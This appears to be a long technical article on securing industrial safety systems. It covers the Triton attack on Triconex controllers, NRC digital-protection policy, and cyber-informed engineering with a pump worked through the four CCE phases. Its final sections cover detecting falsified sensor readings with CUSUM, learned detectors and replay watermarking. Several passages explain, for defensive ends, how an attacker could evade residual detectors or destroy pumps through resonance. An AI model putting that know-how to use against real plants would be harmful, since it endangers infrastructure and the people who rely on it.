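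These figures are of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker. The calculation assumes that the device fails independently of the plant's need for it, so a fault in a given year is unlikely to coincide with a dangerous pressure. An attacker can disable the protection first and then create the danger. If an attacker who can create the danger has an even chance of also being able to disable the safety controller, the chance that the protection fails in an attack is about 0.5, whether λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ or a hundredth of that.

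The figure remains more useful for a relief valve than for a programmable controller. An attacker on the network cannot adjust the valve's spring, so random faults are still the main reason the valve might not open, at least up to the flow it was designed for. For a programmable controller, the owner also has to ask who could change its program. According to Automation World, traditional hazard studies generally left out cyberattacks. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the SIS, but the assessment does not produce a failure rate that anyone could add to λ.

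### Triton

In 2017, attackers took control of a programmable safety system at a petrochemical plant. Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts identified the site as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, targeted Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

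The attackers entered the company's ordinary computer network, then moved through the plant's control network to the safety system. According to the FBI, they used the malware in June and August 2017. The malware gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers, so they could have prevented a shutdown in an emergency. People could have been hurt only if the plant had also entered a dangerous state, whether by accident or through the attackers' actions.

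No such disaster happened. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, which the FBI attributes to bugs in the malware, and the plant automatically went to a safe state. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* quotes the security company FireEye's more specific explanation that code in the controllers' redundant processors failed a validation check. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

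The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment that charges an employee of the Russian institute and alleges two emergency shutdowns. No court has tested the allegations. If one shutdown happened in June and the other in August, as the dates suggest, the first evidently did not lead the plant to find and remove the intruders. An unexplained trip, like a broken centrifuge, could mean an attack or a faulty part, and staff who want to restart a plant will naturally look for a faulty part first.

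The indictment also alleges that the attackers designed the Triton malware to let equipment run unsafely while appearing to run normally. If so, Triton resembled Stuxnet, which had already infected the programmable protection system at Natanz.

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch on the front, with a PROGRAM position that lets engineers load new logic. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, states that Triton needed the switch in that position to deliver its payload. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reports that the key was in program mode during the attack and that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against recommended practice.

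The key was a useful physical barrier, but somebody had left it open. Turning it back after the attack would not have undone the damage. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) found that a compromised controller accepted the attackers' commands regardless of the key's position. Although a person turns the key by hand, the controller's software interprets its position, and the attackers had changed that software. A switch that physically disconnected the programming cable would still have blocked new commands by that route.

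The FBI and ICS-CERT advise owners to lock the controllers in cabinets, isolate the safety network, and show an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is in the PROGRAM position. This advice is sound and inexpensive to follow, but the alarm can be falsified like any other reading on those screens. A lamp on the cabinet, wired to a separate contact on the key switch, would be harder to falsify, as would a daily in-person check of the key positions.

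After the discovery, the attackers again broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, according to the FBI. FireEye found the same group at a second critical infrastructure site, and the Department of Justice describes an unsuccessful attempt on an American refinery company in 2018.

Triton is strong evidence that a safety controller can be separate without being independent, but weaker evidence that programmable protection is a mistake. The plant survived because the controllers compared their processors' code and shut down when the comparison failed. A relay circuit has no such self-check, though it has no code for an attacker to change either. But the attack that the self-check caught was flawed, and there is no reason to expect the next one to contain the same bug.

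### Independent displays in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear regulators have long worried about a related problem, in which one design error disables every copy of a digital protection system at once. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy for such errors. Among other things, it required displays and manual controls in the main control room that were independent of the digital safety system. These let operators see the state of the reactor and start the most important safety functions themselves.

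The policy was costly for plants that wanted to replace old analog equipment, because they might have to install a second, different system alongside the new one. In 2022 the NRC's staff asked for more flexibility. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed letting applicants use risk calculations to justify their level of protection, even for designs with no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023.

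The revised text, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, keeps the requirement for independent displays and manual controls but lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant's design offers a comparable level of safety.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how the staff should apply this. The displays and controls must cover critical safety functions, which for today's reactors include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and sealing the containment building. The manual controls should connect to the safety equipment downstream of anything that the same design error could disable, because a button whose signal passes through the failed digital system would be as useless as the unconnected stop button at Buncefield.

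Under the guidance, the independent displays and controls "do not have to be safety grade or hardwired". They can be digital if their design differs enough from the main system's that the same error is unlikely to disable both. This rule is reasonable for accidental errors, since two teams using different processors and software probably will not make the same mistake.

The NRC's diversity policy offers less assurance against attacks, because the guidance restricts the term "common-cause failure" to hidden design defects. Two digital systems with different software could satisfy the policy and still be open to the same intruder, for example through a maintenance laptop that connects to both. A display that meets the policy is therefore not necessarily out-of-band. The NRC does expect plants to block unauthorised electronic access to safety systems, and mentions one-way hardware links as an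 acceptable method.

The risk-informed route has a similar limitation. The NRC treats a shared failure as not significant if it raises the estimated frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year, with a threshold ten times lower for a large early release of radioactivity. An applicant can cautiously assume that the digital system is certain to fail, but the model still uses accidental rates for pipe breaks and other initiating events. If an attacker could both disable the system and start the event, multiplying the event's accidental rate by the system's probability of failure would no longer describe the risk. A plant therefore needs a separate analysis of attacks.

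In December 2025, the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, the engineering standard for reactor safety systems, and invited comments until February 2026.

### Choosing between programmable and hardwired protection

The best argument for programmable protection is that it can detect its own faults. If continuous self-tests detect 90 per cent of the dangerous faults that would otherwise stay hidden in a safety controller, and staff repair them promptly, a hidden fault rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour drops to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Assuming yearly tests, the controller's probability of failure on demand (PFD) drops from 0.009 to 0.0009. A programmable system can also compare several sensors and record which one tripped first, which helps engineers find the cause.

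Self-tests are much better at finding faults in the logic than in the sensors and valves. A processor can check its own memory continuously, but it may not detect that a valve has jammed open until the valve has to close. Sensors and valves are also exposed to dirt and heat, and usually fail more often than the logic between them. Whether a relay or a processor performs that logic may therefore matter little for random failures, but it matters a great deal for attacks, because the processor can be reprogrammed.

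Complexity also makes programmable systems hard to verify. A technician can test every possible state of a three-relay circuit in a few minutes. The NRC states that nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail, unless the design is relatively simple. In a study for the NRC, Liu and Ma (2026) expect digital systems to improve reliability and monitoring at nuclear plants, but still regard shared failures and reliability estimates as difficult problems.

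Simple hardwired trips are also prone to false shutdowns. If each of ten switches in series opens falsely once every ten years, the plant will stop needlessly about once a year. Each stop loses production, and shutting down and restarting can be dangerous. The Texas City explosion, for example, happened during a start-up.

Voting can almost eliminate these trips. With three switches for each function, the plant stops only when two agree. If each opens falsely s times a year and staff repair a faulty one within a time τ, the rate of false trips is about

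6s²τ

With s = 0.1 and τ equal to one day, that is 0.00016 a year for each function, or once in about 600 years for all ten. Shared causes such as a lightning strike would make the true rate higher. Engineers can build the vote from relays, but the calculation assumes that someone learns of the first faulty switch within a day. A programmable system reports the fault automatically, whereas a relay circuit needs extra contacts and lamps to do so.

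Hardwired protection is also difficult to change. If a plant starts to process a different liquid, an engineer can change a programmable limit in minutes, while a relay circuit may need new switches and a shutdown to install them. This rigidity protects the limit from attackers, but staff may be tempted to bypass a trip that no longer suits the process, and a forgotten bypass wire disables the trip completely.

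For most functions in a large plant, a well-isolated programmable system is probably the better choice, because random faults and poor maintenance are much more common than attacks as sophisticated as Triton. For the few events that could kill people or destroy the plant, a mechanical or hardwired trip is worth having as well. In cyber-informed engineering, this is called an engineered control.

On the water tank, the safety controller and the float switch could each operate a contact, with both contacts in series on the supply to the solenoid valve. Either device could then close the inlet by opening its contact. An attacker who took over the safety controller could stop the water supply but could not overfill the tank. If an engineer wired the contacts in parallel to reduce false trips, both would have to open before the inlet closed, and the attacker could keep the water flowing.

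This arrangement still lets an attacker shut the plant down, which is a serious harm if the plant supplies a hospital or a city. It also does not suit equipment that needs power to make the process safe, such as a fire pump or the pumps that cool a reactor after shutdown, because a cut wire would silently prevent them from starting. The usual remedy is to keep a small current, too weak to start the pump, flowing through the circuit so that a local alarm sounds if the wire breaks. The pump also needs its own power supply and a start button wired directly to it.

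## Cyber-informed engineering in practice

No plant can afford a hardwired trip on every machine, so someone has to decide which machines should have one. Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is a method for making that decision, ideally while the plant is still being designed. Engineers who use it assume that a capable attacker will get into the control system, and they design the equipment so that the attacker still cannot cause the worst physical consequence.

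Risk estimates usually multiply the chance of a harmful event by the size of the harm. Passwords, firewalls and software updates reduce the chance. CIE in effect assumes that a break-in will happen and works on reducing the harm. One reason is the number of flaws that defenders face. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification* (Rebori-Carretero, Graham and colleagues, 2024) reports 26,447 vulnerabilities in 2023 alone. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which developed CIE, had spent years fixing such flaws in energy systems. According to Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, its researchers concluded that nobody could patch them all and that plants needed a physical backstop.

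### From a blackout in Ukraine to a US strategy

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not take back control. The attackers also wiped computers and overwrote the software in devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so the companies could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

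Restoring full remote control took months, so manual operation almost certainly made the blackout much shorter. This worked only because the breakers were undamaged and the companies still had staff who knew how to operate them by hand.

Restoring power manually can be dangerous. In December 2016, attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour with malware that included a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that open a breaker when a line has a fault. The tool did not work, but analysts at the security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had expected crews to reclose the breakers by hand on lines that no longer had protection, which could have wrecked equipment. This is an inference about the attackers' intentions, but it is a good reason to test the relays before closing a breaker.

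In 2016, INL put $300,000 into a research project on consequence-driven CIE (CCE), a four-phase version of the method. *Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Anderson, Benjamin and colleagues, 2017) set out the broader approach. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 helped persuade US senators Angus King and Jim Risch to sponsor the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill.

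The act authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories. The laboratories were to look for new classes of vulnerability in energy control systems and study ways, including analog and non-digital controls, to isolate the most critical systems. A working group was to help develop a national strategy.

A task force under the act sorted weaknesses in industrial control systems into 20 categories, and in June 2022 the Department of Energy published the National CIE Strategy. These are the best-known results, but neither is a field trial of analog controls, so an electricity company cannot learn from them how often a hardwired trip would stop an attack or activate needlessly.

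The strategy's five pillars are awareness, education, development, current infrastructure and future infrastructure, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering*. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* followed in 2023. It is for engineers who design and run physical equipment, and it supplements ordinary cybersecurity standards. It contains questions for each stage of a system's life, from concept to retirement, but no step-by-step procedure.

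In the 2025 analysis process by Lampe and colleagues, engineers define what the system is for, then list its data and describe its automation step by step. At each step they ask what an attacker could cause by blocking data, falsifying an input, changing a command or corrupting a calculation. Finally, they choose protections for the steps where the result would be unacceptable.

### The twelve principles

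*Cyber-Informed Engineering Notes Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) explains the twelve principles of CIE with a key question for each. The table lists them as tasks.

| Principle | What engineers do |
|---|---|
| Consequence-focused design | Identify the functions that must not fail and the worst events that could follow |
| Engineered controls | Choose features that prevent those events or limit the damage |
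| Secure information architecture | Protect important data from manipulation |
| Design simplification | Remove features that the system does not need |
| Layered defenses | Combine protections that will not all fail together |
| Active defense | Plan how to notice an attack and respond |
| Interdependency evaluation | Find out what the system relies on and what relies on it |
| Digital asset awareness | Record every digital device and what it can do |
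| Cyber-secure supply chain controls | Set security requirements for suppliers and check them |
| Planned resilience | Prepare to operate with parts that have failed or cannot be trusted |
| Engineering information control | Keep useful design details away from attackers |
| Organizational culture | Make security part of everybody's job |

Consequence-focused design determines which quantities need an independent measurement. The team first lists the worst events, without asking how likely they are or whether an attacker could cause them. For a 10-metre water tank, these might be an overflow that floods an electrical room and an empty tank that leaves a hospital without water. Both depend on the water level, so the level needs a gauge outside the control system, though the temperature of the pump house probably doesn't.

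Digital asset awareness is based on the observation that any digital device is essentially a general-purpose computer programmed for a particular job, so an attacker can make it ignore an input or change a stored value. An inventory of digital devices is therefore also a starting point for listing the parts that two measurements might share. The inventory has to include instruments that look analog but contain a processor.

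Design simplification applies to product features that nobody uses. Switching them off may hide them from ordinary users, but an attacker who gets in can switch them on again. If a plant needs only a local pressure reading, a gauge without a radio is safer than one with its radio disabled. However, Wright and Lampe warn that simplification can reduce what operators see. Removing the remote readout from a tank that staff visit once a week closes a path for attackers, but it could leave a leak unnoticed for six days.

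The principle of secure information architecture covers measurement as well as networks. Wright and Lampe ask how independent the key data are of one another, and whether engineers can verify them from the process itself, from analog controls or from historical values. Under the principle of organizational culture, they also ask what ensures that operators consider sabotage when they investigate an anomaly.

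### Engineered controls and INL's database

Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* defines engineered controls as design features that remove avenues of attack or limit an attack's consequences. Unlike a firewall, which protects data and access, an engineered control protects the process, so it should still work after the firewall has failed.

Lampe and Gold describe three ways to build an analog control. For the tank, an engineer could replace the controller's pump logic with a float switch that starts and stops the pump. The engineer could instead keep the controller and wire a float switch in series with it, so that the pump runs only when both allow it. The third option is to leave normal control alone and add a switch at 9.5 metres, beyond the limits set in software.

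The third option, which Lampe and Gold call a boundary mechanism, is usually the easiest to add to an existing plant, but an attacker can still do harm inside the boundary. Lampe and colleagues' battery thermostat, for example, disconnects a module that gets too hot, but an attacker could keep the module slightly below the trip temperature and wear out its cells. The attacker could also lower the temperature limit in the battery's computer, so that modules disconnect at ordinary temperatures and the battery cannot supply backup power. The thermostat cannot prevent these disconnections because it acts only at a higher temperature.

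Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has begun to collect such designs in its *Engineering Controls Database*, which it released as a dataset in January 2026 to provide clear examples and guidance. Conklin sorts engineered controls into six families. The examples in the table are illustrations for a pumping station, not entries from the database.

| Family | Purpose | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Remove the avenue of attack | A motor drive with no network connection |
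| Recognize | Reveal that something is wrong | A pressure gauge with its own opening into the pipe |
| Resist | Limit how far performance falls | Pipes that withstand the highest pressure the pump can produce |
| Redirect | Steer the process back or stop further damage | A vibration switch that cuts power to the motor |
| Restore | Shorten the recovery | A spare motor in the store |
| Reconfigure | Adapt after an incident | A new physical speed limit on the drive |

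An independent gauge belongs under "recognize", and it limits harm only if somebody acts on its reading. Its specification should therefore include what to do when the gauge and the screen disagree, as in the 6 per cent rule for the water tank.

The label "engineered control" also does not guarantee independence from software. INL describes the database's controls as acting at "the physical and algorithmic levels". An algorithmic control might be a few lines of controller code that keep a valve from opening when the pressure is too high. Such code can block a false command from the network, but Lampe and Gold acknowledge that it remains exposed to an attack on the controller's own logic. Anyone using the database to protect against a Stuxnet-like threat would need to avoid the algorithmic controls, or at least not rely on them alone.

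### A pump taken through the four phases

CCE applies these ideas to a whole organisation. In Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively*, Sam Chanoski of INL said CCE was the first practical version of CIE to come into widespread use. In an invented example, a water utility uses three large pumps, each with a variable-speed drive, to send all of a town's water over a hill. The pumps resonate at 70 per cent of full speed, so software in each drive skips the range from 65 to 75 per cent.

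**Consequence prioritization.** The team looks for events that the organisation could not tolerate. In an interview with Buntz, Andy Bochman of INL described these as failures that would threaten a company's survival. Losing the billing system for a week is a nuisance. Losing one pump is expensive, but the other two can meet demand. Losing all three would leave the town without water, and new pumps of this size might take a year to arrive. The team therefore ranks the destruction of all three pumps first.

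**System-of-systems analysis.** The team traces everything the pumps depend on, including the drives, the controllers, the power supply, the maintenance contractor and the documents that describe them. It finds that one laptop configures all three drives and that the utility keeps the commissioning report, which gives the resonant speed, on an ordinary office file server.

**Consequence-based targeting.** The team now plans the attack as an adversary would, using the events and system information from the first two phases (Cook and Freeman, *CCE Phase 3*). In this plan, the attacker gets the resonant speed from the file server, infects the laptop, waits for the contractor's next visit, deletes the skipped speed range from each drive and sets the drives to 70 per cent speed. The screens can show full speed throughout.

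**Mitigations and protections.** The team looks for the cheapest place to break this chain. It should lock up the report and the laptop, but the attacker may find another way to the drives. A vibration switch on each pump, with its own sensor and a relay that cuts power to the motor, works however the attacker gets in.

The switch has to distinguish resonance from normal running. For a rotor that is slightly out of balance, the speed of the shaking motion is proportional to

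r³/√((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where r is the running speed divided by the resonant speed and ζ measures the damping. With ζ = 0.05, the expression is about 2.8 at full speed (r = 1.43) and 10 at resonance (r = 1), so the shaking is about 3.6 times faster at resonance. If a healthy pump vibrates at 2.5 millimetres per second, it will reach about 9 at resonance. A trip at 7 leaves room on both sides, even if the switch is 10 per cent out.

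The pump also passes through resonance whenever it starts or stops, so the switch needs a delay of perhaps five seconds to avoid tripping each time. An attacker who knows about the delay could repeatedly hold the pump at resonance for four seconds at a time. The shaking builds up in less than a second, so these short bursts could still do damage. A relay that also trips on the third burst of vibration within an hour would prevent this, provided operators do not routinely restart the pump more often than that.

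A vibration switch set by a screw or dial is safer than one set by a computer. PCB Piezotronics, a sensor manufacturer, describes a "smart" vibration switch with a USB connection. If it were set with the same laptop that configures the drives, it would no longer be an independent check.

Even a good vibration switch blocks only one way of destroying the pump. The attacker could also close the outlet valve and let the pump heat the water trapped inside it, so the casing needs a temperature switch too. The attacker could still cut off the town's water by tripping all three vibration switches, but only until someone reached the station and reset them, perhaps two hours later. Destroying the pumps would leave the town without water for a year. Engineers who use CIE often accept the risk of a short outage to prevent permanent damage.

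### Operating without trustworthy screens

An outage stays short only if people can run the plant by hand. For planned resilience, Wright and Lampe recommend preparing "diminished operating modes", including one for when staff are unsure whether the system's data are valid. Each mode needs a defined trigger, a description of how the plant will run, and regular practice. They also ask whether anyone has verified that manual operation does not depend on automation.

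*Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) proposes an exercise called "Day Without Automation". Participants map what a system automates, imagine 24 hours without any of it, work out what would fail, and then design safeguards. Because the exercise takes place around a table, it is cheap, but it will not reveal that a handwheel has rusted solid or that the only person who knows the valve sequence has retired. A utility would learn more by then running one pump by hand for a few hours.

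Some modern equipment cannot be run by hand. A microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels and batteries, relies on electronics that adjust voltage and frequency many times a second, faster than a person could. In Lampe and colleagues' microgrid example, the owner installs hardwired relays and a network disconnect that operators can reach. If the microgrid is compromised, operators isolate it and run the site on ordinary grid power. This is a sensible fallback unless the grid is also down, in which case the site needs a generator that does not depend on the microgrid's controls.

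On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged controllers and wiped computers at grid connection points serving more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The grid operators lost communication with the sites and could no longer see the state of the equipment. The farms kept generating, which limited the harm, because their local equipment evidently did not need outside instructions. But the grid operators could not have reduced the farms' output remotely if the grid had needed it, so continued generation was a safe default only because supply and demand remained in balance.

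That April, an attack on a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, showed the value of physical limits. The attackers opened a valve and released about 500 extra litres of water a second for about four hours before anyone stopped them. The river could carry far more than that, so nobody was hurt. A downstream flow gauge with its own alarm could have revealed the open valve within minutes, but the valve's small size did more to prevent a disaster than a gauge would have.

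These cases, like the American water incidents of July 2026, mainly involved a loss of control or communication. The manipulated displays in the Iranian-affiliated campaign are a harder test because staff have to decide to stop relying on a screen that looks normal.

### Adoption, cost and evidence

CIE has government support and a modest following in industry. Oberhaus reports more than 35 CCE training and security engagements with large US utilities and defence installations, 11 companies licensed to offer the method, and over $40 million in federal funding since 2018. The funding paid for developing the method as well as for the engagements.

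The first partner was Florida Power and Light. INL's team planned an attack on the company's system and identified engineering changes that would stop it from spreading. Oberhaus calls the trial a success that fundamentally changed how the company ran its digital systems. In a later project, INL studied thousands of miles of a gas company's pipelines and narrowed the main concern to a handful of compressor stations. The company can use this result to decide where to spend its money, but it does not show that the stations are now safer. Both accounts come from INL, which promotes the method.

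Walker, writing for WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing centre, notes that independent cyber-physical safety systems are also among the centre's 15 security fundamentals for utilities. Culler and colleagues suggest that states could score grant applications partly on CIE, and mention an Idaho drinking-water grant for which applicants can earn bonus points this way. Their estimates of the staff a state would need add up to roughly half to one full-time job.

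Whether the scoring changes any designs will depend on its weight. At 5 per cent, the example Culler and colleagues give, an applicant with a strong proposal could ignore CIE and still win. Their stricter option, making CIE documents a condition of the award, would be harder to ignore. They also offer a sample requirement that an engineer could test: a microgrid must power a hospital for seven days even if its automation is unavailable.

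No published measurement shows that organisations using CIE suffer less harm from attacks. INL commissioned Rebori-Carretero and colleagues to find a way to measure the benefits, and they explain that this is difficult because victims seldom publish detailed losses and it is hard to find two similar organisations of which only one uses CIE. Nobody can arrange the best comparison, which would be an organisation that suffered similar attacks before and after adopting CIE.

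Their proposed substitute is a draft scale on which an organisation scores 1, 3 or 5 for each principle. It measures how thoroughly the organisation has adopted CIE, so it cannot show whether adoption works. They do cite evidence that early security spending saves money. In a study of American healthcare, for example, protecting medical records cost about $1.6 million on average when done in advance and $11.3 million after an incident. But hospitals that wait for a breach may differ from the others in many ways, and findings about records systems may not apply to industrial equipment such as pumps.

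The return on a single control is easier to calculate, at least on paper. Rebori-Carretero and colleagues give the standard formula:

return = (benefit − cost)/cost

Suppose the water utility's three vibration switches cost $9,000 to buy and fit, $15,000 to test over ten years, and $20,000 in needless stops, a total of $44,000. Losing all three pumps in an attack would cost $6 million, and the switches would prevent this in 90 per cent of attempts, saving an average of $5.4 million per attempt. They pay for themselves if the chance of such an attempt over the ten years is above 0.8 per cent, or about 1 in 120.

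| Chance of attack in ten years | Expected benefit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10,800 | −75% |
| 0.8% | about $44,000 | about 0 |
| 2% | $108,000 | 145% |

Nobody can say which row is right for a particular town. CIE's assumption that the attacker gets in helps engineers design the switch, but it doesn't help the owner decide whether to buy one, because setting the chance at 100 per cent would make almost any control look worthwhile. The owner may find it easier to justify the switches by their ordinary use, since they also stop a pump with a failing bearing, and the utility's repair records show how often bearings fail.

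### Doubts about a return to analog

Automation made plants safer in many ways, and some engineers worry about losing those gains. Lampe and Gold, who favour analog controls, accept that automated systems are more precise and consistent than people and keep staff away from dangerous equipment. These advantages are a strong reason not to run a refinery by hand, but they are little reason to reject a vibration switch that acts only after the automation has failed. They do weigh against replacing digital control entirely with physical logic, which is probably worth doing only for simple tasks such as keeping a tank full.

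Scale is a more serious problem. Lampe and Gold concede that engineers often design these controls for one specific situation. A firewall rule can go out to a thousand sites in an afternoon, but someone has to choose, set and test a vibration switch for each type of pump. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Knowledge Hub* responds to this problem with reusable material, including workbooks for microgrids and substations, a tool for batteries, and the database. These should save time on common equipment, but sites will still need an engineer who knows the resonant speed of a particular pump.

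The analysis also takes time from many people. In Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience across critical infrastructure*, Curtis St. Michel of INL says the work involves leadership, operations, engineering, procurement, cybersecurity and legal staff. A small water utility may have one person doing most of those jobs, which makes a full CCE study unrealistic. It would get much of the benefit from listing the three worst things that could happen to its equipment, with a physical safeguard for each.

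Others doubt that cybersecurity always justifies its costs and think the costs of a breach are often exaggerated or unclear, according to a representative of the British security company NCC Group quoted by Rebori-Carretero and colleagues. The pump calculation partly supports this view, because the switches lose money if the chance of attack is 0.2 per cent. But the objection is weakest for cheap controls on equipment that takes a year to replace, and engineers following CIE start with that equipment.

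Analog devices can also fall outside the rules that require owners to look after digital ones. Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents* describes a US grid disturbance involving an analog sensor at a power plant. The grid's cybersecurity rules did not apply, partly because the plant was too small and partly because the sensor did not use a routable network protocol. Nobody had attacked the plant, but the article argues that an attacker could exploit the same kind of design weakness. An owner who installs an analog trip for security should therefore put it on the same inventory and inspection schedule as the digital equipment it backs up, even where no regulator requires it.

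## Checking readings against physics and side effects

Even in a plant that follows cyber-informed engineering, most sensors will have no independent gauge. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to catch false readings with little or no new equipment on the process. These methods all depend on something the attacker has not falsified, and they differ mainly in what that is.

### Predicting the next reading

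A tank cannot gain water that did not flow in. A computer that knows the last level and the flows can therefore predict the next level:

ŷ = y₀ + (q_in − q_out)Δt/A

Here y₀ is the last level reading, q_in and q_out are the inflow and outflow, Δt is the time since the last reading, and A is the tank's area. The residual, r = y − ŷ, is the new reading minus the prediction.

Suppose the 10-metre tank has an area of 50 square metres, takes in 6 cubic metres a minute and lets out 3. The level should rise by 6 centimetres a minute. If an attacker freezes the level reading at 5 metres, the residual is −6 centimetres every minute. With ordinary prediction errors of about 1 centimetre, an alarm set at 4 centimetres would sound almost at once.

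A smaller falsification can hide among the ordinary errors, so many detectors add the residuals up. In a common method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), the running total for readings that are too low is

S = max(0, S₀ − r − b)

where S₀ is the previous total and b is an allowance that stops ordinary errors from building up. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h, and a matching total catches readings that are too high. Let b be 0.5 centimetres and h be 10. If the reading slips 1 centimetre further below the prediction each minute, the total grows by about 0.5 centimetres a minute. The alarm sounds after about 20 minutes, when the reading is 20 centimetres too low.

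An attacker who knows b can stay within it. Malicious code that sees the flow readings can report a level exactly 0.5 centimetres below the prediction every minute, and the total stays at zero. A controller trying to hold the level at 5 metres then lets in slightly too much water, and the tank overflows after about 17 hours while the screen still shows 5.0 metres. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the falsification began, and the detector raised no alarm before the level crossed its safety limit.

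Over the 17 hours of the slow attack on the tank, 250 cubic metres more water flows in than out, about 4 per cent of the inflow. A daily water balance would reveal this difference if the flow meters had errors of 0.5 per cent, but errors of 3 per cent could easily hide it.

An attacker who controls all three readings can evade this check. Suppose the true inflow is 6 cubic metres a minute, the true outflow is 3, and the level has reached 9 metres. The attacker reports an inflow of 3, an outflow of 3 and a steady level of 5 metres. These false readings balance, and the computer makes its prediction from them, so the residual is zero and no choice of b or h reveals the attack.

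Protecting the outflow meter alone would not help either, since the attacker only has to report an inflow that matches it. The plant needs an independent level gauge or independent meters on both flows. Operators can calculate the change in level from the two flows, although meter errors add up over time.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

Writing equations for a whole plant is laborious, so many newer detectors learn normal behaviour from recorded data. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four of them. With no attempt to hide the attacks, three of the detectors flagged only 63, 47 and 28 per cent of the abnormal readings. The most effective crude falsifications, which a person could have recognised as fake, cut each figure to about 6 per cent or less. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from published descriptions, so the originals may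 have been somewhat better.

The fourth detector checked how the sensors relate to each other and how they change over time, and it caught the crude fakes. But it caught almost nothing when the attacker replaced all the readings with a recording of normal operation. When the attacker could replay only two of the three sensors, the detector still flagged 77 per cent of the abnormal readings. One reading that the attacker can't change is therefore valuable against a simple replay, though an attacker who adjusted the other two to match it would presumably avoid detection more often.

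Azzam and colleagues accept that some attacks will get past a detector. They calculate in real time whether an undetected attacker could push the plant from its current state into a dangerous one, and how close to danger the plant might already be. The result is a warning that could prompt operators to save data or take precautions, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

The same reasoning shows how often someone should check the tank. If the flow readings are genuine, an error missed by the detector above can grow by at most about 0.5 centimetres a minute, on top of the 10-centimetre threshold. If the screen shows 5 metres, the true level could reach 9.5 metres in a little under 15 hours. Someone still has to read the glass level tube, but a reading every eight hours would catch the error before it exceeded about 2.5 metres.

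### Adding a secret signal

A recording of normal operation obeys the laws of physics, so the replay at Natanz could look right. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a talk announcement by the engineer Bruno Sinopoli, compares the replay to intruders playing back old security video. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Sinopoli worked out when an ordinary detector would miss such a replay and proposed a remedy.

Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, set out the result. The computer keeps an estimate of the plant's state and corrects it with each reading. Whether a replay goes unnoticed depends on the matrix

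𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC)

Here A describes how the plant evolves by itself, B the effect of commands, and C how the sensors respond to the plant's state. L is the controller's rule for computing commands, K determines how strongly each reading corrects the estimate, and I is the identity matrix. If 𝒜 is stable, any initial mismatch between the estimate and the recording shrinks toward zero, and the alarm rate is then no higher than the detector's normal false-alarm rate. If 𝒜 is unstable, the mismatch grows and the detector almost certainly catches the replay.

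For the stable case, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the commands, often called a watermark. A live plant responds to the signal, and an old recording cannot contain the response. The signal also disturbs the process. In their analysis, the usual measure of control cost, which combines deviations from the target with control effort, rises by

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

where Q is the covariance of the added signal, V the penalty on control effort and S a matrix that reflects the future cost of a deviation. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. For a plant with one command, this is simply a constant times the variance of the signal. The average rise in the detector's statistic during a replay is also proportional to Q, so a more visible signal always costs more.

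Larger secret changes to the tank's inflow expose a replay sooner but disturb control more. Suppose a secret sequence raises or lowers the 6-cubic-metre inflow by 1 per cent each minute, which changes the level by 0.12 centimetres. The computer predicts the level without this change and checks whether the residuals follow the secret sequence. If the other errors are independent and about 1 centimetre, it needs roughly 1,500 readings, or 25 hours, to keep false alarms and missed replays both at 1 per cent. Changes of 5 per cent would cut this to an hour, but the control penalty would be 25 times as high. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) also found, in a simulation of four connected tanks, that detection took much longer once the signal was weak.

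Azzam and colleagues warn that this trade-off may be unacceptable in a safety-critical plant. Operators would not want to vary a reactor's coolant flow at random just to test its sensors. Random variation is much better suited to a tank whose level can safely change by several centimetres.

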